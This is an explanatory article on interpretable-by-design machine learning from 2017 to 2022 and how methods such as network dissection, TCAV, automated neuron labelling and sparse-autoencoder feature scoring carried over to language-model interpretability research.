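# What interpretable-by-design research of 2017 to 2022 left to language model interpretability

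## What was interpretable-by-design research, and what did it promise?

Interpretable-by-design research is a branch of machine learning that tries to build models people can partly understand. Researchers constrain a model's structure or training so that some of its computation passes through quantities with known meanings, such as a score for "striped" or a measured resemblance to a particular training photograph. The idea is older than modern neural networks, since linear regressions and small decision trees already have this property by most accounts. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers tried to give it to deep networks, mostly ones that classify images. They produced self-explaining networks, concept bottleneck models and prototype models, as well as a measuring technique called network dissection. The approach promised explanations that could not diverge from the model, because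 they would be part of it, with little or no loss of accuracy. Interpretability researchers have since turned mainly to language models, and it is not obvious how much of the earlier work they carried over.

### Units, directions and tokens

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies those numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In image networks, a unit is usually a channel, which repeats the calculation at every place in the picture, producing a map of activations.

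Take an invented layer with only two units, and four photographs:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half of unit 1 plus half of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Striped shirt | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Brown horse | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Brick wall | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Neither unit alone picks out stripes, because unit 1 is as high for the horse as for the shirt, and unit 2 is as high for the wall as for the zebra. The combination in the last column separates the striped things from the rest. If one plots the activations with a unit on each axis, this combination is a line running diagonally between the axes, which is why researchers call it a direction. A single unit is a direction that lies along an axis. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, each with its own axis, but the arithmetic is the same.

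A language model does this kind of arithmetic on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer then adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

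$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP part, an ordinary layer of units followed by a second set of weights, works on each position separately. Researchers call the running total $h$ the residual stream. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the total at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Researchers can also apply the final weights to the total at an earlier layer to see which tokens already score highest, a shortcut called the logit lens.

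It makes little sense to ask what a single number in the residual stream, such as the 512th, stands for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that one could apply a random linear transformation to a set of word vectors, undo it in the next weights, and have an identical model with entirely different numbers on its axes. The same is true of the residual stream. The units inside an MLP or an image network are different because the ReLU acts on each one separately, which sets the axes apart from other directions. Even there, the meaningful directions are not guaranteed to line up with the axes.

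### Two routes to a readable model

Post-hoc interpretation tries to explain a finished model, for example with a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a classification. Interpretability by design builds something readable into the model through its architecture or training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of design methods, offers a causal test for telling the two apart: in a designed model, the readable part is on the path of the computation, so changing it changes the output. Deleting a heat map doesn't change the classifier's answer, but if a model has to compute its answer from named scores, switching "striped" from 1 to 0 may change "zebra" to "horse".

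The test depends heavily on the word "readable", since altering almost any unit of an ordinary network also changes its output. Some models have a side channel, a path that carries information past the named concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these models as interpretable by design, though they accept a weaker match between explanation and computation in exchange for better performance.

Researchers use the vocabulary inconsistently. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as names for the same thing. Barez and colleagues reserve "interpretable-by-design" for structural constraints such as sparsity, and put concept bottlenecks, which impose meanings that people chose beforehand, in a separate category. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*,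 make the more usual distinction. They classify concept bottlenecks as interpretable by design and probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations, as post-hoc. They also report that the field still has no consensus on what "interpretability" means.

Lipton (2016) had already complained, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that many papers called a model interpretable without saying in what sense. He distinguished several meanings of the word. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and intermediate result has an intuitive meaning. A third meaning requires guarantees about the training procedure, for instance that it converges to a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation is separate from all three, and is the only kind of explanation that people can give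 for their own decisions.

Separating these senses of interpretability casts doubt on the common view that linear models are readable and deep networks are not. Nobody can step through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and heavily engineered inputs may have no plain meaning. Small models can also mislead. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency as inputs. Lipton advised defining interpretability before making any claim about it. In these terms, the image researchers of the following years mostly sought decomposability, and only for part of the network, usually its last few steps.

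### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for designing readable models came from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Her essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited by its 2019 journal publication) concerns decisions such as bail and medical treatment. By an "explanation" she means a second model that imitates the first. She argues that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so an explanation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases misrepresents it in the other 10%, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are.

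An imitation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe it, because two models can reach the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can put weight on race even if the original doesn't use race as an input. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Heat maps for images also fail as explanations. On one photograph of a dog, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, and neither shows what the network does with the pixels it marks.

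Rudin rejects the standard defence of black boxes, which is that readable models are generally less accurate. She reprints a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises, and notes that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and repairing the data brought significant gains. On records from Broward County in Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

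She also explains why she expects such models to be common. A finite dataset usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. She argues only that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Her argument doesn't provide a method for finding that model, and the search can be computationally hard.

The claim that "explanations must be wrong" holds for explanations as Rudin defines them, which stand in for the whole model. It applies less well to a narrow claim about one part of a network, which a researcher can check by changing that part and watching the output. Gao and colleagues, who favour interpretability by design, grant that such interventions are more faithful locally, but they object that the findings are too fine-grained to add up to an account of the model.

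The more damaging reply concerns the data. Rudin's strongest cases all use tables. Columns such as age, prior arrests and missed payments have a meaning before any learning starts, so a short rule that uses them is meaningful too. Single pixels and audio samples have no such meaning. Rudin concedes much of this in an appendix, where she writes that algorithms perform similarly on "meaningful structured covariates" but that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech. She also grants that sparsity, the form of simplicity she prefers for tables, makes no sense for pixels. For images she relied on prototype networks from her own group, which she reported were approximately as accurate as the networks they started from, though harder to train. She therefore had good grounds for saying that people assumed interpretable models lose accuracy without showing it. She could show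 that there was often no loss for tables, but she had just a promising example for images and none for models that write text.

Researchers also could not simply replace an image network with a decision tree. Ji and colleagues explain that trees need predefined features and do not fit the gradient-based training by which a neural network learns its own. Most designs of the period try to get around this by having a deep network produce the features and a readable component use them.

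### Faithful and plausible explanations

Rudin wrote that inherently interpretable models supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) did not think that calling a model inherently interpretable could establish this. They separated two properties that papers often treated as one: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they suggested that the worst case may be a judge mistaking a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

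They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would work better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights are a sign of a correct answer, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model works. So neither users' better performance nor their ratings of how good an explanation looks are evidence of faithfulness.

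They write that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and that models designed to be interpretable should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their recent example was attention weights, the numbers that set how much one position in a text draws on each of the others. These had been considered inherently interpretable until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on them. The warning also applies to other designed models. If a model uses a score labelled "striped" to compute its output, the score can pass the causal test of Gao and colleagues and still carry information about something other than stripes.

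Jacovi and Goldberg also thought the usual standard was too strict. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will find an input where it fails. They wanted researchers to judge how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. If they are right, Rudin's observation that explanations are sometimes wrong doesn't settle whether to use them, though her objection might still persuade a defendant who is among the one in ten given a wrong explanation.

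### Four lines of work

David Alvarez Melis and Tommi Jaakkola at MIT introduced self-explaining neural networks in 2018. These networks learn to compute a set of basic concepts and a relevance score for each, then combine them into a prediction.

Prototype models came from Rudin's group at Duke, in papers by Oscar Li and colleagues in 2018 and Chaofan Chen and colleagues in 2019. These models compare a new image, or parts of it, with stored references tied to training images, and base their predictions on the similarities.

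Pang Wei Koh and colleagues at Stanford and Google gave concept bottleneck models their standard form in 2020. The network first predicts concepts that people named in advance, then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT published *Network Dissection*, the oldest of the four, in April 2017. It scores how well each unit of an image network matches visual concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours.

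Network dissection can be applied to any convolutional network, the usual kind for images, after training and without changing it. Although it is not a design method, it belongs to this history because it gave the period its measure of readability. Researchers had been publishing pictures of what activated a unit and leaving readers to judge. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer follow-up, describes the advance as a move from qualitative visualisations to "measurements of interpretability". These measurements let researchers designing for readability test whether one architecture or training method gives more readable units than another.

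### When one unit means several things

Scoring units one at a time works best if each unit stands for one thing, but many don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues report that clean units seem rare in large language models. They suggest this is because of superposition, in which the network packs more features into a layer than it has units, so the features overlap. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the spokes of a pentagon. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart, so a feature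 at full strength also registers at about 0.31 of that strength on the spokes on either side. This interference does little harm as long as two features are seldom present together, but each axis now responds to several features, so reading the axes one by one doesn't separate them.

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to undo the packing. Researchers train this second network on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list by a decoder $D$. Training minimises

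$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

the error of the rebuilding plus a penalty that pushes entries towards zero. The hope is that each entry of $z$ stands for one feature, with its own direction in the original space. Superposition is still a hypothesis where large language models are concerned. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units to go round, and they note that sparse autoencoders can find readable features where there is no superposition at all.

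### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: Bau and colleagues publish network dissection.
- 2018: Self-explaining networks and the first of the Duke prototype networks appear. Rudin posts her essay.
- 2019: Chen and colleagues publish the prototype network known as "This looks like that". Language researchers argue over whether attention weights explain anything.
- 2020: Koh and colleagues introduce concept bottleneck models, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask for proper tests of faithfulness. Chris Olah and colleagues set out the Circuits programme, which treats trained networks as readable features joined by understandable algorithms.
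- 2022: Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in toy models. They also try out SoLU, an activation function meant to give language models more readable units.
- 2023 to 2024: Researchers apply sparse autoencoders to language models, and by mid-2024 to ones with billions of parameters.
- 2025: Sun and colleagues publish CB-LLM, a language model with a concept bottleneck and a side channel next to it.
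- 2026: Gao and colleagues survey design methods for language models, and Barez and colleagues include them in a wider survey, among them transformers trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero.

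## Can the units of a network be given names?

In network dissection, Bau and colleagues treat each unit of an image network as if it outlined one kind of thing in a photograph. They measure how well the unit outlines each of about 1,200 concepts, then name it after the best match if that match is good enough. Researchers now label the internal parts of language models with much the same procedure, although they have replaced nearly every component of it.

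### How network dissection scores a unit

The method depends on photographs in which people have already marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Its 1,197 concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

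The researchers pass every Broden image through the network and record each unit's map of activations. For each unit they find the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They stretch the map to the size of the photograph and keep the area above that level, which serves as the unit's outline, or mask. Then they compare the mask with the area labelled with a given concept. For unit $k$ and concept $c$, the score is

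$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the unit's mask on image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled area. The sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant type. The name of the score, intersection over union, describes the sum: the number of pixels that lie in both areas, divided by the number that lie in at least one. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

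Suppose the whole dataset had only 20,000 pixels, so a unit's mask would cover 100 of them. If 150 pixels show lamps, and 50 of those lie inside the mask, the union is 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels and the score is 50/200, or 0.25. That would be a good result, as *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* highlights bus and aeroplane detectors that score above 0.25.

The cut-off is far more lenient. With 10 lamp pixels inside the mask, the score would be 10/240, or 0.042, and the unit would still count as a lamp detector, although 90% of its mask lies on other things. Chance would put fewer than one lamp pixel in the mask, so the match is not a coincidence, but "lamp" would poorly describe what activates the unit. The fixed size of the mask also makes common concepts harder to detect. If sky covered 3,000 of the pixels, a unit whose mask lay entirely on sky would score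 100/3,000, or 0.033, and fail.

Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks. They counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in a layer, and moving the cut-off changed these counts but not the ranking of the networks. ResNet, a very deep network, had detectors for more concepts than the older and shallower AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise places had detectors for more concepts than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

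### Human raters and a random rotation

To check the names, the researchers used a version of AlexNet trained on places. An earlier study had collected short human descriptions of its units, and raters confirmed these for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Raters looked at 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or the method had supplied it. They accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human ones.

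The results were worse in the first layer, at 37% against 82%, because Broden had few words for the simple patterns those units detect. Even in the last layer, raters accepted only 39% of the method's labels for texture units. These percentages also exclude the 62 last-layer units for which people had no valid description.

Naming units makes sense only if there is something special about them. An earlier study had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units, and Bau and colleagues treated this as the default view. They tested it by rotating the last convolutional layer. If $f(x)$ is the list of 256 activations at some position, they multiplied it by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that every number in the new list was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rest of the network, $g$, can undo this by applying the reverse rotation first:

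$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r), \qquad r = Qf(x).$$

The rotated network therefore gives exactly the same answers as the original. But the number of distinct concept detectors in the layer fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In the longer paper, the later layers also learned from scratch to use rotated activations. After retraining, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

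So the units of this layer matched human concepts much more often than random directions did, a difference that the network's accuracy did not reveal. However, the experiment did not compare units with well-chosen directions. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work by Fong and colleagues in which a fitted combination of units represented a concept better than any single unit. The rotation experiment also can't show whether a unit has only one meaning, because network dissection reports only the unit's top-ranked label. A unit that passes the cut-off for both horses and bicycles is named after whichever scores higher.

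### Longer labels and open vocabularies

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced single-word names for units with formulas that join concepts using AND, OR and NOT. The program starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. For a unit that network dissection had called "bullring", the program produced a list of pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluding football fields. The unit's score rose from 0.05 to 0.17, and the unit evidently detects sports grounds in general.

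Over the whole layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, since a longer formula has more ways to fit. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas for 128 units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% contained unrelated things. Some of the meaningful combinations had no name in Broden. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails. A 2025 follow-up, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, notes that this step-by-step search may miss the best formula and estimates that an exhaustive search in the original setting would take $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations.

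Mu and Andreas also tried their method on text, three years before the best-known work on naming the neurons of language models. Their network classified whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The available concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words in the data and the amount of overlap between the sentences. Many units followed crude cues. One was active when a word such as "sitting" appeared only in the second sentence, which made the network more likely to predict contradiction. The text network's predictions were less accurate when units with high scores were active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas the image network's were more accurate (0.31). A unit that a few words can describe is probably too simple for the reasoning the text task requires, so ease of naming was a warning sign in that network.

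The formulas still used Broden's words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes descriptions in ordinary English. Its creators collected the 15 images that most activated each of 20,000 units, from seven networks, and had three people describe what the highlighted regions had in common. They used the resulting 60,000 descriptions to train a captioning model. For a new unit with image regions $E$, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

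$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

The first term favours what a person would probably write about these regions. The second, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2, penalises phrases that people would write about almost any unit. MILAN can describe a unit with a phrase such as "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in Broden. On networks left out of its training, its descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for textual similarity to human descriptions, against 0.21 to 0.25 for network dissection's labels. MILAN had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from descriptions of the same kind. MILAN also made some mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes.

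*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human labels. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions, which can estimate how well any word fits any picture. CLIP scores each of the 20,000 most common English words against every image in an unlabelled collection. The method then records a unit's average activation on each image and names the unit with the word whose scores best match those activations. Labelling all the units in five layers of a large network took four minutes.

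Each unit in a network's final layer stands for a class with a known name, so a description of the unit can be checked against that name. With Broden's images and vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58% of the units tested, against 44% for network dissection. Hidden units have no known names, and there Oikarinen and Weng found the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. CLIP-Dissect is faster than network dissection, but it relies on another model to judge whether a picture contains a lamp at all, whereas network dissection used pictures in which a person had marked where the lamps were.

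### When language models write the labels

A text equivalent of Broden would need labels for every topic, tone and grammatical role in each passage. Large language models offered an alternative, since they can read a set of passages and describe what they have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 this way to label all 307,200 neurons (the usual term for units in language research) in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

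GPT-4 first reads excerpts in which a neuron is active, together with its activations, and writes a short explanation. In a separate step it receives only the explanation and some text, and simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $\hat{a}_t$, over all the tokens together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

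An explanation's score is 1 if the activations it predicts rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's real activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. OpenAI also described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting".

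Even the best scores were misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". On the four tokens "from 2000 to 2001", the real activations might be 0, 10, 0, 0 and the simulated ones 0, 10, 0, 10, for a correlation of 0.58. But the score comes from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random, and a random excerpt seldom mentions 2001, so the faulty explanation would usually get a perfect score. Network dissection was stricter in this respect, because every lamp that a "lamp" unit missed, anywhere in the dataset, enlarged the union and lowered the score.

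Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that an explanation covered, and collected other sentences in which the neuron was active. The neurons responded to 64% of the words their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. The neuron for "days of the week" did not respond to a mention of Thursday, and was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these top-scoring neurons, an explanation's original score had almost no relation to how well it did in the audit (a correlation of −0.1). When Huang and colleagues changed the neurons' values, they found no evidence that the model used these neurons for the concepts in their explanations.

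Researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, each of which is supposed to have one meaning. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used system for describing these features. For each feature, they recorded activations on 10 million tokens, then showed 40 short excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, which wrote a description. At their prices, describing a million features would cost 200 dollars.

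They also replaced simulation with yes-or-no tests that need less compute. In detection, a model uses the description to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Features scored significantly higher than neurons, which supports the idea that a better choice of directions makes naming easier. But a feature belongs to a second network that approximates the model, rather than to the model itself, so even a good name for a feature describes the model less directly than a good name for a unit did in 2017.

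| Step | Network dissection | GPT-4 on GPT-2 neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Images with labelled pixels | Unlabelled text | Unlabelled text |
| Possible names | 1,197 concepts | Any short explanation | Any short description |
| How the name is chosen | Highest overlap with a labelled area | GPT-4 reads excerpts | A language model reads excerpts |
| Score | Intersection over union across the dataset | Correlation with simulated activations on ten excerpts | Often accuracy at recognising active excerpts or tokens |
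| Human role | Labelling the images, rating some of the names | Writing explanations for comparison, rating some of GPT-4's | Rating a sample of descriptions |

In the first column, a single calculation gives both the name and the score, using labels that people made without seeing the network. In the other two columns, a model generates the name and a model, sometimes the same one, tests it. This allows names that nobody thought of beforehand, but it makes layers harder to compare by counting concepts, since two differently worded descriptions may mean the same thing.

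### The trouble with strongest activations

Most of these methods name a unit by looking at what activates it most. Network dissection ignores everything below the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, and MILAN uses 15 images. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how this can go wrong with text. BERT is a Google language model, and the version they used turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences that gave it the highest values.

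The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. In text from the question site Quora, they were questions about what songs meant, while in Wikipedia they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident answer about what the neuron represented.

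Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or chosen at random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain these results by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to share a pattern, even if the direction itself means nothing. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at its edge differ from those of other datasets. They found some directions along which a word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets, but the top ten sentences were a poor way to identify them.

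This seems to contradict the rotation experiment, in which random directions did much worse than units. Part of the reason may be that BERT's output resembles the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect single axes to be meaningful. The two studies also used different measurements. The longer network dissection paper mentions a rotated direction for detecting heads. The image patches that activated it most strongly looked highly consistent, but its overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Raters who saw only those patches might have underestimated the damage done by rotation.

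The problem persists in sparse autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations were concise and specific but failed on weaker ones, while descriptions based on the whole range could be too broad to be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for its labels. The labels were usually right when they predicted that a feature would be active, but they missed over a third of the cases in which it was. The paper attributes the misses to labels that mainly reflect the examples that activate a feature most strongly.

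Methods for naming features vary in 2026. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and has two language models test each other's descriptions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still names features from at most five top-activating examples. Some researchers now use agents that propose, test and refine explanations, as in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026).

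### How good are recent labels?

A feature named "harmful requests" might activate on only some harmful requests, and the examples that activate it would not reveal the ones it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this by having a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then counting how many also activate it. This restores the check for missed cases that was part of network dissection's score.

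They applied it to features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor passages do not explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

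By this measure, about 6% of the well-scored features had seriously misleading names, which is fewer than the BERT study might suggest. But the researchers kept only 2,061 of their original 10,000 features, dropping those that were rarely active or did not respond reliably to shortened excerpts. The remaining features may be simpler than average. Larger autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more features, also had lower average sensitivity.

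Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, raises doubts about the scores themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of fuzzing tests. Its active examples are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's peak, so the most active token is nearly always the ninth. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 features of the smallest GPT-2 model, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The website had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. With the marks in inactive examples placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880, still slightly ahead on average.

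OpenAI's simulation test had a similar flaw. The released files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

In the few fuzzing examples where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, language models rarely followed it, so Chen does not conclude that they had been exploiting these cues. But a high score is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Chen recommends publishing each score alongside that of the best such rule, and also built a fairer simulation test from text cut at random points. On this test, the activations predicted by a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation with the actual ones, over 49 features, of 0.331 when it was given the correct descriptions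 and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. The descriptions therefore contain information about when a feature is active, but a model given only the description still predicts the activations rather badly.

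## Can a concept inside a network be located and changed?

Network dissection can show that a unit is active wherever lamps appear, but not whether the network uses that unit. It also looks for concepts only in single units. Two projects from 2017 and 2018 each addressed one of these limits. TCAV looked for concepts along any direction in a layer, and GAN Dissection changed the values of units and recorded the effect on the output. Both have close counterparts in language model research, but only GAN Dissection's influence on that research can be clearly traced.

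### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), a method that lets a user define a concept by example. Someone who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" answer collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one experiment, 30 pictures per concept were enough. The network turns each picture into a list of activations at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector, $v_C$, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side.

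The next step measures how the score for a class, its logit, would change if the activations moved slightly along this vector. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network's calculation of the logit for class $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

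Suppose a layer has two units and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra logit rises by 2 for each extra point of activation in unit 1 and falls by 1 for each extra point in unit 2, the sensitivity is (0.6 × 2) − (0.8 × 1) = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images with a positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have one, the score is 0.8.

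Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and used a t-test to check whether the scores differed consistently from 0.5. In some layers of an image-recognition network, "dotted" had high scores for zebras, but the test rejected these scores. The results that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines, but also "female" for aprons, although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

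"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", the 2018 paper that introduced TCAV, tests the method in an experiment where the right answer was roughly known. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and the share of wrong captions varied between networks. A network that still did well on pictures without captions must have been using the image. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. When 50 people looked at heat maps from two of the networks, they correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

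The last example was a model that graded an eye disease from photographs of the retina. TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm for the "mild" grade, although doctors associate it with a worse grade, and the model often rated mild cases as moderate. The doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less importance. TCAV could not do that, though concept bottleneck models later let people correct a concept's value by hand.

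### Switching units off and on

TCAV calculates the effect of a tiny change without making one, whereas in *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made large changes and observed the results. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into a picture while a second network learns to tell its pictures from real photographs. Their generators produced scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms.

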